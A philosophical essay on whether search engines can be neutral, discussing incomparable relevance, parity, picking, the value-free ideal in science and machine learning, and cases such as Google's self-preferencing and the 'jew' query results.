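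One argument against incomparability begins with ordinary inferences. People who accept that "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" conclude without hesitation that Kyle's is better. If papers could be incomparable, this inference would be faulty, because Taylor's paper might fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better.

Another of their arguments relies on the principle that a good thing is better than a thing that isn't good. Likewise, a relevant page should be more relevant than a page that isn't relevant. Suppose two long pages about hurricanes are almost identical, but one is just good enough to count as relevant and the other falls just short. Anyone who believes in incomparability should expect some short page about Katrina to be incomparable with both, since the long pages hardly differ. But if the short page is relevant, it is more relevant than the long page that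 falls short, and if it isn't, the relevant long page is more relevant than it. Either way, the short page is comparable with one of the long pages. A believer in incomparability therefore has to give up either a principle that sounds obvious or the expectation that small differences leave incomparable things incomparable. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments that rest on this principle, and the dispute continues.

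Dorr and colleagues think vagueness explains why it seems so clear that neither hurricane page is more relevant. When people say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't not bald either, they mean only that he is not definitely one or the other. Likewise, people who say that neither page is more relevant may mean only that neither is definitely more relevant. Dorr and colleagues also notice that defenders of incomparability often hedge. The philosopher Hans Kamp, for example, asked whether Smith, who is better at mathematical problems, is cleverer than the more quick-witted Jones, and wrote that this is "perhaps not clear". Dorr and colleagues find the idea that a single weighting is correct no more incredible than the idea that one cent can make the difference between a good career and one that isn't good.

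Phillips-Brown mentions that some philosophers contest incomparability but does not pursue the point. If they are right, step 3 is false, and an engineer who picks weights is guessing at a fact. She can guess wrongly while caring only about the right answer, so she need not bring in any outside value. This is a serious defence of neutral search.

How far the defence helps the engineer depends on what vagueness is. Some philosophers think a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. On this view she doesn't know the right order, but it's hard to see what evidence could improve her guess. (Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, says it is a minority position that hard choices are hard only because of ignorance.) Others think nothing fixes where the boundary lies. It is then true that some order is right, but no particular order is definitely right, and she isn't missing any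 information. The set of admissible weightings fits this second view well, since one could say that a page is definitely more relevant than another exactly when it ranks higher under all of them.

On either view, the engineer can't use relevance to decide how to rank pages one and two. Dorr and colleagues can say that the aim settles the order of the pages, but nobody knows how to build that order into a search engine. A further question is whether she can rank them without relying on some other value, for instance by drawing the weights at random.

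### Pages on a par

Both sides of this dispute assume that if two things are comparable, one must be better than the other or they must be equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it. She adds a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

Her example in *Hard Choices* (2017) is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. A diner who tastes both may find neither better, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were, adding whipped cream that improved the pie would make it better than the sorbet, and the diner may still find neither better. The same test works on the hurricane pages. Raising page one's informativeness from 9 to 10 improves the page under any weighting that counts informativeness. Yet it still trails page two with equal weights, by 5.75 to 6.25, and still leads with the other weights, by 7.1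 to 5.3.

Chang concludes that the sorbet and the pie do differ in tastiness, but that the difference favours neither. She reserves "incomparable" for pairs that have no such relation. Phillips-Brown uses it for any pair in which neither is better and the two are not equal, so pages on a par are incomparable in his sense. Step 4 therefore still holds if she is right. But if the two hurricane pages are on a par, they are similar in relevance and both far more relevant than the hotel's page, so relevance leaves open only which of the two comes first.

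An engine cannot treat pages that are on a par as ties. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), who write about decisions by robots, point out that parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. Suppose page one is on a par with page two. An improved version of page one can also be on a par with page two, even though it is better than the original. If pages on a par had to share a position, the improved version and the original would share one too.

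Some philosophers doubt that parity exists. One argument for parity starts with two things that are clearly comparable and changes one of them in small steps. It relies on the premise that no small step could make them incomparable. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this may be the same fallacy as concluding that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one takes away. The objection does not affect the dessert test. If that test is sound, the order of some pages is open, whether or not "on a par" is the right name for their relation.

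A ranking by score does not show any of this. Wang explains that giving each option a single score presupposes that all the options are comparable, so a program that sorts by score will produce an order even where none exists. The usual alternative, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. It would discard the hotel's page and keep pages one and two, but it does not show whether the options it keeps are incomparable, equal or very unequal. Researchers used this method to study the sharing of donor livers in the United States. They simulated hundreds of policies, set aside those that others beat on deaths, fairness between regions and distance travelled, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

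### Personalised results and direct answers

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to the user. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that people should settle such choices by committing to one option.

Personalised search partly does this. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an engine that takes a query literally, like a servant filling a customer's order, with one that works out the purpose behind it, like a librarian who knows the reader's habits. An engine that knew about the student's presentation could tell that she needs page one. But a purpose can leave the weights open even when the engine knows it. A complete record of the child's searches might show only that she is curious about hurricanes. The engine might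 also use that record to predict which page she will click, but that makes the page more relevant only if relevance just means what people click.

Another approach lets the searcher set a weight herself. *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload* (2025) gives each result the score

S = λC + (1 − λ)R

where R measures how closely the result matches the query, C measures how well it represents the whole body of results, and the searcher chooses λ, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose one result has an R of 0.9 and a C of 0.4, and another has 0.6 and 0.8. The first leads by 0.80 to 0.64 when λ is 0.2, and the second leads by 0.70 to 0.65 when λ is 0.5. A searcher who chooses λ tells the engine something about her purpose, and if Chang is right about commitment, she may be making up her mind as she does so. This narrows the gap. It doesn't close it, because engineers still decide which weights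 to hand over, how to measure C, and what value λ has for people who never touch it.

Phillips-Brown extends both his definition and his argument to search engines that answer a query directly. A direct answer has the advantage that it can combine the formation of hurricanes with the story of Katrina, which a list of links can't do. But its length is limited, and one topic has to come first. A 200-word answer might devote 150 words to how storms form and 50 to Katrina, or the reverse, and for the curious child, relevance doesn't settle that division any more than it settles the order of the pages. Unlike a scoring formula, a language model can consider several objectives and say that a choice is hard, as Wang notes, and it can also ask the child what she would like to know. If the question makes her realise that she cares most about Katrina, her purpose has changed and the order may be settled,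 but if she just wants to hear about hurricanes, it is still open.

The weights are also harder to find in such a system. In another version of Farzi and Dietz's method, a language model reads the four grades for a passage and produces the final label itself. Its instructions describe what each label means but give no weights for criteria such as exactness and coverage. An auditor would have to estimate the weights by changing one grade at a time and recording when the label changes.

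## Whether values must settle what the aim leaves open

An auditor who recovered an engine's weights would still not know why it has those weights and not others. Phillips-Brown thinks we can know part of the reason without an audit, because if relevance doesn't fix the weights, values other than relevance must. He takes this step in one sentence, and it is the weakest step in his argument. If relevance doesn't decide between the two hurricane pages, a coin toss, a habit, a typing error or the first number an engineer thinks of could decide instead. None of these is a value, and his condition on neutrality excludes only values.

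### Drawing lots

He does consider choosing at random. In his example, two Democrats and four Republicans are running for president, and a newspaper that can interview only one of them decides to draw lots. It could draw from all six candidates, or draw a party first and then a candidate from that party.

| Chance of an interview | Draw among candidates | Draw a party first |
|---|---|---|
| Each Democrat | 1/6 | 1/4 |
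| Each Republican | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Democrats together | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Republicans together | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If the newspaper picks at random from all the candidates, it treats them alike but is twice as likely to interview a Republican as a Democrat. It can treat the parties alike by picking a party at random first, but then each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican. Phillips-Brown concludes that the newspaper can't be neutral with respect to both the candidates and the parties. The same is true of a search engine that receives the query "interview of presidential candidates" and finds six pages, one for each candidate, that are incomparable in relevance.

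It doesn't help if the newspaper tosses a coin to decide which draw to hold, because then neither the candidates nor the parties have equal chances. Each Democrat has a 5/24 chance of getting the interview and each Republican has a 7/48 chance, so the chance that a Democrat gets it is 5/12.

An engine that drew its weights at random would have the same trouble. Suppose every combination of weights on the four dimensions of relevance is equally likely, ignoring that relevance rules some of them out. With the scores given earlier for the hurricane pages, page one comes first about 39 per cent of the time. But if the engineers split informativeness into breadth and depth, keep the old score for both and draw five weights, page one comes first about 61 per cent of the time. They could shuffle the pages themselves instead, but then a publisher who splits one article into five pages gets five chances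 at first place instead of one.

So no lottery is even-handed between every grouping, and somebody has to decide which one to hold. But Phillips-Brown needs more than this. His condition doesn't require equal chances for anyone, and an editor who draws among candidates because she never thought to group them has let in no value about parties. One could reply that some value must have decided between the lotteries, but that assumes that a value must decide whatever relevance leaves open, which is the point at issue. The example works against someone who recommends lotteries because they are fair to everybody, but not against someone who claims only that a random draw brings in no political values.

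### Picking

People also settle open questions without drawing lots. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in a paper that Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* names as a major influence on his work. A person chooses when her preferences determine which option she takes, and picks when she takes one without any reason to take it over the other. In Al-Ghazali's old example, a hungry man in front of two identical dates would starve if he could act only on a reason for preferring one.

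Pettigrew, in a review of *Normal Rationality*, Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, explains that picking is so common because people often either don't know how their options differ or know that the differences don't matter to them. They then adopt rules for such cases. A shopper may always take the left-hand can of soup, but it would be wrong to infer that she prefers left-hand cans. By the same reasoning, we can't infer from a weight of 0.30 that the engineer valued something that 0.30 promotes and 0.31 doesn't.

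The newspaper example does not apply to this case. *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from a formal lottery, and describes the picker as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Since she isn't holding a lottery, she doesn't have to decide which options to include in one.

The hurricane pages differ from the two dates. The hungry man is indifferent, so a little honey on one date would settle his choice, while a small improvement to page one would not settle the order of the pages. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) concerns hard cases, in which reasons support each option but do not settle which to choose. Perhaps the word "picking" applies only to cases of indifference. But the defender of neutrality needs only to show that an engineer can take one option without a reason that favours it over the other, and it is hard to see what would prevent this.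 For example, she might train two networks from different random starting points, find that both do equally well on every test she cares about, and install the first.

Phillips-Brown could reply that she had a reason to stop deliberating, such as saving time. But that is a reason to have some order, not this particular one, and his condition ignores motives that don't affect the order. The reply is stronger when convenience does affect the order. Pettigrew suggests that the shopper adopts her left-hand rule instead of randomising because randomising takes more effort. Similarly, an engineer who gives all four dimensions equal weight because that is easiest to program has ranked page two first because of convenience. Convenience is a modest value, but it is external to relevance, so it still counts under his condition.

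Other people may also demand a reason that the engineer never had. Courts acquit when the evidence is balanced. They could let each judge pick a verdict, but Pettigrew explains that societies adopt the presumption of innocence because picking would have unjust consequences and because they would rather free the guilty than convict the innocent. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit held that standard decision theory suits middle-sized decisions, while very small and very big ones need separate treatment. Setting a weight can be a very small decision for the engineer and a very big one for the owner of a website. That is a good argument for making the engineer justify the weight, but it doesn't show that she relied on a value when she picked it.

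### The value-free ideal

Philosophers of science have argued about the same step for seventy years. The value-free ideal is the view that only epistemic values, meaning values that lead to truth, should affect the core of scientific reasoning. The usual list of these is Thomas Kuhn's: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Rudner argued against the ideal in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), and Phillips-Brown names that argument as a parallel to his own.

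Rudner based his argument on something scientists do as scientists, which is to accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner did not rely on the fact that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their prejudices into the laboratory, because a defender of the ideal can reply that the choice of problem comes before the science and that the prejudices are failures to meet the ideal.

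A little decision theory makes the point exact. Let a be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis and b the cost of rejecting a true one. If the hypothesis has probability p, accepting it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)a < pb, that is, when

p > a / (a + b)

If releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the threshold is 0.999. If selling bad buckles is three times as bad as scrapping good ones, it is 0.75. The evidence for the hypothesis supplies p but not a or b.

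A scientist can have a threshold without considering how bad each kind of mistake would be. Rudner himself quotes a statistics textbook on the customary significance levels of 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent: "There is nothing sacred about these three values". Someone who uses 5 per cent because everyone in her field does has weighed no mistakes. She behaves as if she had chosen a ratio of a to b, but that doesn't show that she has, just as the shopper's behaviour doesn't show that she likes left-hand cans. Rudner answers that making such decisions "haphazardly" leaves an essential part of scientific method out of control, and he adds that he is reconstructing that method rationally, not describing what every scientist does. His argument therefore gives scientists a strong reason to consult other values when they set thresholds, but it doesn't prove that they always do.

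The best-known reply is Richard Jeffrey's, from 1956. On the usual reading, he held that scientists should never accept or reject hypotheses, only report how probable the evidence makes them, and should let whoever has to act weigh the consequences. Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) that Jeffrey was less confident than this. Jeffrey wrote that people seem driven to such a view if accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's business, and he saw great difficulties in it.

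Rudner anticipated this objection and answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Defenders of the ideal respond that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. This seems right about private confidence, but publishing a number is an act, and a scientist who publishes one has decided that she has checked it enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but gives a new argument for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise policymakers, based partly on the difference between private and public decisions.

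Jeffrey's reply has no good counterpart in search. An engine could show four scores beside each page and let the searcher weigh them, but it would still have to display the pages in some order.

Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among specialists that the ideal is untenable. New defences keep appearing, but he reviews many of them and finds that they generally fail. Tobias Henschen's 2021 distinction between conventional or pragmatic reasons and value-laden ones bears directly on picking, because it implies that a scientist who follows a convention need not have made a value judgement. Brown replies that pragmatic considerations are no less problematic than other non-epistemic values. He is right about convenience, which counts for or against an option as any value does. Henschen's distinction is more plausible for a convention, like the 5 per cent significance level,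 that a scientist follows without thinking it better than another.

Buchholz offers a more limited defence. Designers of machine-learning models often have to give up some accuracy to get a model that people can interpret, and many philosophers think that designers can strike this balance only by appealing to non-epistemic values. Buchholz denies that this is true in every setting.

All these defences depend on separating epistemic values from other values, and Helen Longino denied that anyone could do this cleanly. She compared Kuhn's list of standards, which includes consistency with accepted theories, with a list from feminist philosophy of science, which includes novelty, meaning departure from those theories. If accepted theories have helped to keep women out of view, people who are content with that will prefer consistency, and people who aren't will prefer novelty. On her account,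 then, choosing either standard over the other is political.

Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, takes a further argument from Longino, that an epistemic value can take on the politics of the setting in which scientists apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 at the same dose for both sexes. Some twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case. The example is less convincing than the argument about novelty. The dose was wrong, and a researcher who cared only about truth already had enough reason to check it on women, though politics may explain why so few people thought to do so.

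If Longino is right, Phillips-Brown's definition also has a problem, because it depends on separating an aim from the values outside it. Katrina is more salient than Hortense partly because journalists gave it more coverage. An engine that counts salience towards relevance therefore relies on the journalists' judgement of what matters, and it could do so while fully meeting his condition.

### Extending the arguments to machine learning

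Johnson applies these arguments to programs that learn from data. Any finite set of data fits more than one pattern, so engineers must add assumptions before a program can make predictions about new cases. She argues that even a superhuman engineer, immune to money and ambition, could not do this without relying on social or ethical values. An engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one will have to justify the preference, and the justification will eventually refer to what the program is for and whom it affects. The engineer must also decide how much error to tolerate. Being right 70 per cent of the time may be enough for a program that recognises people to switch on office lights, but one that does so to steer a car should be nearly perfect.

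Johnson suggests in a footnote that if the engineer stops giving justifications, stopping is itself a pragmatic decision and so depends on non-epistemic values. This repeats the step from "no further reason" to "some other value". Sterkenburg objects that this suggestion presupposes an account of justification on which designers must actively decide to stop, when they may simply stop.

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, tries to reach a similar conclusion from a theorem. Roughly, according to "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method does better than the others across all possible problems. Suppose a program is given some pages labelled relevant or irrelevant and has to guess the labels of four more. Averaged over the sixteen possible combinations of those four labels, any set of guesses gets exactly two right, whether the program extends the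 pattern in the labelled pages or guesses the opposite. Dotan infers that predictive accuracy cannot favour one theory over another. Simplicity and the other epistemic virtues would then need a justification that doesn't rest on accuracy, which is hard to give, and she argues that non-epistemic values are the natural way to fill the gap.

The result depends mainly on averaging over all sixteen outcomes as if they were equally likely. That assumes from the start that the old labels carry no information about the new ones, which Sterkenburg says begs the question. Without that assumption, the theorems still show that a program needs some assumptions to learn, as Hume had already shown about people. Even when one way to fill a gap is natural, there may be others.

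### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg separates a learning algorithm's general rule for learning from data from its assumptions about the particular subject. He and Peter Grünwald had argued in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that many standard algorithms should be understood as needing a model as well as data for each application, and that the bias is in the model. He now argues that there can be epistemic reasons for both the rule and the assumptions.

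The basic rule for classification selects, from a set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. A theorem justifies this rule. If the set is simple enough, and the examples come independently from the same source as the future cases, then with enough examples the rule will probably find a model almost as accurate as the best in the set. For a set of 1,000 models that sort things into two classes, about 8,500 examples are enough for a 95 per cent chance of coming within five percentage points of the best. An engineer who relies on this theorem cares about accuracy, but she needn't have consulted any social value. She must also assume that the future cases resemble the examples, which may be false.

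Sterkenburg's example of assumptions about a subject is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits, using zip codes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. The designers gave the network a structure that reflects two facts about images. A detector that finds a useful feature in one part of an image will probably be useful elsewhere, and a 7 that moves slightly to the left is still a 7. They adopted these assumptions because they believed them, just as a chemist generalises from a single sample of a salt because she knows that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form.

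Sometimes knowledge of the subject doesn't settle the choice either. Sterkenburg cites a 2005 paper by Kristen Intemann for the point that a lack of further epistemic reasons does not by itself give other values a role. He adds that if Hume was right that nothing ultimately justifies an inductive assumption, then social values don't justify it either, since otherwise they would solve Hume's problem of induction.

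A value might still motivate a choice without justifying it. Sterkenburg borrows a case from the philosopher Zina Ward, in which a politician who owns nursing homes votes to expand health benefits for the elderly. He does it for the money, but the justification he cites is inequality in health care. An engineer who merely picks has neither a motive nor a justification for taking one option over another, so values play no role in the pick.

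However, Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that algorithms are value-free. LeCun's team wanted few misread digits, but their training method needs a measure of error that changes smoothly, and a count of mistakes jumps from one whole number to the next, so they trained on the average squared error instead. They also had to choose the network's starting weights, and chose random ones. They could not settle either choice on grounds of truth alone, and practical considerations such as ease of computation played a part. Sterkenburg thinks that any real algorithm involves judgements of this kind, though he leaves open whether they belong with ethical and social values. He also admits that he kept ethics out of the argument this far by considering the learning algorithm alone. Decisions about the data, the measure of error and the use of the finished system affect one another, and ethical and social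 considerations plausibly influence the algorithm through those connections.

### Which impossibility claim survives

Phillips-Brown says that external values necessarily decide between pages that relevance leaves unranked. He has not shown this, and it seems to be false by his own definitions. An external value decides between two such pages only if the engine ranks one above the other because of that value. An engine doesn't do this if its engineer picks the weights or copies them from a table of random numbers. Phillips-Brown could save the claim by calling anything other than relevance a value, but then a programming fault would be a value, and failing to be neutral would have little to do with tobacco money or a tour guide's kickbacks.

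If he is right about incomparable pages, he has shown that relevance alone cannot produce a complete ranking. "We rank by relevance and nothing else" is therefore never a full description of how an engine works. A company that makes this claim should still explain how it ranks the pages that relevance leaves unordered, even if the explanation is that somebody picked an order.

A practical version of the claim is probably true of every large search engine. Companies test changes to the weights and keep the ones that do better on some measure. Where relevance doesn't decide between two versions, the measure has to include something else, such as speed, computing cost, clicks or complaints. A company could avoid this only if its staff ignored everything they learned about the weights' effects, apart from relevance, when choosing which to keep.

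This version depends on how people build and run search engines, so Phillips-Brown cannot derive it from the concept of relevance. It is also very easy to satisfy, since an engineer who settles a close call in favour of the faster-loading page makes her engine non-neutral, as does a company that ranks its own shops above better ones.

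## The roles a value can play, and the case against neutrality as an ideal

Phillips-Brown names two roles that a value can play when two pages compete for the same query from a searcher with a given purpose. An engineer who uses loading speed to settle a close call makes nobody's results less relevant, but a company that ranks its own shops above better ones makes some searchers' results less relevant.

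An external value *overrides* relevance if the engine ranks a less relevant page above a more relevant one because of that value. It *supplements* relevance if the engine uses it to order two pages when neither is more relevant than the other.

He defines supplementing for incomparable pages but also applies it to ties, so the definition should cover both. Suppose the hotel from the earlier example pays to appear above the two pages about hurricanes. Its page comes last under every weighting, so money overrides relevance. If the engine puts page two above page one because page two carries more advertisements, money only supplements relevance. Leaving out a relevant page is an extreme way of overriding relevance.

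An external value can also be present without doing either. Suppose an engine adds 0.1 to the score of every page its owner runs. The owner's map scores 0.70 for relevance and the best rival's scores 0.65, so the owner's map would come first even without the bonus. If the rival then improves its map to 0.75, the owner's map stays first with 0.80, and the bonus now overrides relevance. Someone who had checked only the earlier results would have found nothing wrong.

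Overriding is avoidable. Google can stop placing its own products above more relevant ones. An engine can avoid overriding even for millions of pages by sorting them all with any one admissible weighting. A page that is more relevant than another ranks higher under every admissible weighting, including the one the engineers use.

Supplementing is harder to avoid, because the engine has to put incomparable pages in some order, and if Phillips-Brown's impossibility argument holds, an external value has to decide that order. He therefore thinks we should ask *whether* a value may override relevance, while for supplementing the only question is *which* values should do it. A company that lets its engineers pick may avoid supplementing, but it then has to defend picking. Tossing a coin between pages that discourage suicide and pages that explain how to do it would be hard to defend.

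A search engine cannot always let relevance decide wherever it can and let another value decide the rest. Suppose advertisements earn the engine three pence a visit on page one, two pence on page two, and a penny on an improved version of page one. The improved version is more relevant than the original, but relevance does not settle how either compares with page two. Ranking by revenue puts the original above page two, and page two above the improved version. No list can satisfy all three comparisons. If the engine ranks by revenue alone, relevance does not settle the order of any two neighbouring pages, yet the original ends up above its improved version. An engineer who checks only neighbouring pages can therefore override relevance without noticing.

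### Direct and indirect roles in science

Philosophers who gave up the value-free ideal still had to say which roles values may play, so that a researcher couldn't declare a drug safe just because she would like it to be. In *Values in Science*, Heather Douglas distinguishes direct from indirect roles. A value plays a direct role when it is a reason for a choice, as when a scientist rejects a method because it would make primates suffer. It plays an indirect role when it helps a scientist decide whether the evidence is strong enough, given how bad it would be to be wrong. Douglas allows both roles when scientists choose projects and methods or decide what to do with their results. When they interpret evidence, she allows social and ethical values only the indirect role.

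One of Douglas's examples concerns rats that had received dioxin, a pollutant, for two years. Toxicologists evaluated slides of the rats' livers three times over twelve years and disagreed about some of them. A toxicologist's values play an indirect role if she calls a doubtful slide malignant because missing a cause of cancer would be worse than a false alarm. They play a direct role if she calls it malignant because she wants the government to ban dioxin, which Douglas regards as wishful thinking.

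The two toxicologists may give the same slide the same label, and the difference between them may be hard to state. Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, objects that the distinction is ambiguous, because it could concern either the logical role a value plays or whether the scientist intends the consequences she is weighing. Douglas replies that she means the logical role, and that observers can often detect a direct role from a pattern of behaviour, because someone who is only being cautious should change her mind as new evidence reduces the uncertainty. An auditor could test a search engine similarly, by checking whether a rival's page rises once it has become better in every respect.

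By Douglas's standard, a value that supplements relevance plays a direct role, since it is the engine's reason for putting one page first. She would not allow values to play this role in interpreting evidence. If the evidence leaves two hypotheses open, liking one of them is no reason to believe it. But a scientist can leave the question open, while a search engine has to return its results in some order. Putting a page first is also not a claim that the value could make false, unless the company has told people that the first result is always the most relevant.

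Values can also play indirect roles in search engines. Suppose a company thinks that showing an image of child abuse is 99 times as bad as removing an innocent image. It should then remove any image with more than a 1 per cent chance of showing abuse. The wish to protect children plays a direct role in the company's decision to have a filter and an indirect role in where it sets the threshold.

Douglas also discusses a rule from Daniel Steel and Kyle Powys Whyte that is closer to Phillips-Brown's distinction. Under this rule, other values should not conflict with values that promote truth, so, roughly, they may supplement the aim of science but not override it. Elliott objects that which values promote truth varies with the context and may be clear only in hindsight. Engineers have a milder form of this problem, because they often can't tell whether relevance settles the order of two pages.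 Matthew Brown objects to giving evidence automatic priority, since evidence can be suspect and value judgements can come from careful inquiry. Phillips-Brown doesn't propose automatic priority for relevance either, since he thinks it is sometimes right to override it.

### The cases

His clearest example is child abuse material. It is relevant to people who search for it, so an engine that excludes it puts protecting children ahead of relevance. Presumably this is good because it protects children, and we can explain that without mentioning that the engine has become less neutral.

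How the engine does this also matters. According to InformIT's *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, by the legal scholar Eric Goldman, Ask.com reportedly blocked results for certain terms, including "pedophile". A parent looking up the warning signs uses that word too. Removing the images and blocking the word both put the same value ahead of relevance, but blocking the word withholds much more from people who mean no harm.

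Phillips-Brown's example of bad overriding is a dominant search engine that ranks its owner's products above more relevant ones, as the European Commission found Google had done. He also imagines a market of forty search engines, each with a share of less than 3 per cent, where some put their own products first and tell their users so. He suggests that this may be fair, because searchers can decide whether to use such an engine. Profit overrides relevance in both cases, but the companies differ in how much power they have.

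Phillips-Brown credits Goldman's work for the idea that small engines may fairly do this, but Goldman was defending something milder. What he calls bias mostly results from engines optimising their content for users, and much of that counts as the pursuit of relevance under the aim-based definition. Manne and Wright, in *If Search Neutrality Is the Answer, What's the Question?*, come closer to defending self-preferencing. They argue that it is a product of competition, and that a firm with several services generally has efficiency reasons to favour its own. They disclose that Google has given money to the centre that funded their paper. Phillips-Brown's example depends a good deal on the operators' honesty, because searchers could not leave in protest if the forty engines kept quiet about what they were doing.

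A search engine that penalises a rival isn't always overriding relevance. Grimmelmann wrote on Laboratorium that Google had admitted to penalising price-comparison sites, but that hundreds of these were "me-too" sites with interchangeable functions, which did little for a shopper who had typed in a product's name. If he was right, demoting them served relevance, even if it also helped Google.

The query "jew" is the hardest case. In 2004 Google's top result for it was Jew Watch, an antisemitic site. *The Google Dilemma* (Grimmelmann, 2009) describes how an activist asked people to link the word to a Wikipedia article instead. Neo-Nazi sites tried to link it back to Jew Watch, but the Wikipedia side eventually won. Petitioners asked Google to remove Jew Watch entirely. Google posted a notice saying that the results disturbed it too, but left them unchanged. Snopes quotes Google's explanation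 that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes".

Grimmelmann did not accept this excuse, because Google's programmers had chosen the criteria that put Jew Watch first. Google gave a different answer when the company Search King sued over its sudden demotion in 2002. As Grimmelmann paraphrases it, Google argued that if it had adjusted the results by hand, it would have had a good reason. Search King seems to have been charging clients to link to one another to raise their rankings.

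Phillips-Brown notes that some people who search for "jew" want antisemitic pages, and that hiding those pages from them overrides relevance. Grimmelmann considers this a serious intrusion on their autonomy, while the German government wants the pages hidden. Without taking a side, Phillips-Brown says the two disagree about whether social justice should override relevance at some cost to autonomy, and that asking whether the engine is neutral cannot settle the disagreement.

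That is right about searchers who want antisemitic pages, but many people who type the word presumably want to learn about Jews, and for them Jew Watch was a bad result even judged by relevance alone. Google seems to have blurred this difference again in 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that questions about the Holocaust were leading people to neo-Nazi sites, and that Google was at first reluctant to act because it wanted to preserve the integrity of its algorithms. About a week later, it announced changes that would bring up more credible pages. A page of lies doesn't help someone who asks a factual question, so Google could have made the change on grounds of relevance alone.

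In the last two cases, external values supplement relevance. In one, pages that explain methods of suicide and pages that try to dissuade people are sometimes incomparable in relevance to the query "suicide", and an engine then puts the dissuading pages first to save lives. Phillips-Brown compares this to a grocer who puts the healthy cereal at eye level. It is a nudge, since every page is still available. The objection that nudges are manipulative is weaker here than in most places, because any other order would also steer searchers towards something. In the other case, an engine ranks black-owned businesses above white-owned ones whenever their pages tie or are incomparable in relevance, much as some employers favour black applicants over equally qualified white ones.

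### Neutrality and fairness

Phillips-Brown also tries to give an example of a neutral engine that is unfair. He reasons that it is presumably sometimes fair to break ties in favour of black-owned businesses, and that a neutral engine would never do this, so it is unfair at those times. This doesn't follow. A café may fairly give pensioners a discount, but the café next door isn't unfair because it charges everyone the same. For his example to work, fairness must *require* breaking ties this way, and he hasn't shown that it does.

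The algorithm that scored patients by their predicted costs is a better example, since it may have been neutral and still led hospitals to pass over Black patients who needed extra care.

| | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | A program that adds up votes and responds to nothing else | An accurate predictor of medical costs, when a hospital uses it to decide who gets extra care |
| **Non-neutral** | One of forty small engines that openly puts its own products first | A dominant engine that puts its own products above more relevant ones |

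There are examples of both fair and unfair systems among those that are neutral and those that aren't, so we can't infer whether a system is fair from whether it is neutral.

### Whether neutrality has any weight of its own

One could accept all these verdicts and still think that neutrality matters. It is right to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if you need to take an injured stranger to hospital, but the promise still counts for something, which is why you owe the friend an apology. Neutrality might likewise be a good thing that children's safety outweighs. Phillips-Brown concludes from a mixture of good and bad cases that neutrality is in itself neither good nor bad, but the mixture alone doesn't establish this.

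A comparison in which only neutrality varies supports his conclusion better. Suppose two engines return identical results for every query. At the first, an engineer picked an admissible weighting for no reason. At the second, she chose the same weighting because it takes the least computation. Only the first engine can be neutral. If neutrality mattered in itself, something should be lost at the second engine, but it is hard to say what, since no searcher gets a worse page and no website gets fewer visitors.

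A defender of neutrality could change the example so that the engineer chose the weighting because a website bribed her. Many people would then think the second engine worse, even though its results are the same. They would be right to object, but their objection is to the bribe. The engineer has betrayed her employer, and the results would have been different if another site had offered more. If she had instead chosen the weighting because it took the least computation, she would have betrayed nobody, but the engine would be no more neutral.

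### What people want neutrality for

Perhaps hardly anyone holds the view this argument opposes. The Raffs wanted neutrality so that small companies could compete. Google's *Maximise access to information* argues for leaving objectionable pages in the results because society works best when people have access to a wide variety of sources. Scientists and philosophers have also had practical motives for wanting science to be free of values. Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* mentions resisting suppression by states and religions and guarding against personal interests, though it also mentions hiding the social side of scientific work. According to *Looking beyond values*, the ideal was meant to give people with different values reason to believe the same results.

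Phillips-Brown can accept that neutrality would be worth having if it secured such things. How well it secures them varies from one to the next.

Autonomy is probably the most popular reason. Even Grimmelmann, quoted in *you can't be neutral on a moving search*, granted that the search neutrality movement is right that "Search is about user autonomy". *Don't Censor Search* argues that making search less useful makes it harder for people to lead self-directed lives. But autonomy is a reason to give people relevant results. It counts against most overriding and gives almost no guidance on which of two incomparable pages should come first. People might even have more control over a system that openly includes other values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes feeds in which users express the values they want to see more of, such as tradition or openness to change.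 It objects that the values in current feeds are a side effect of ranking for engagement.

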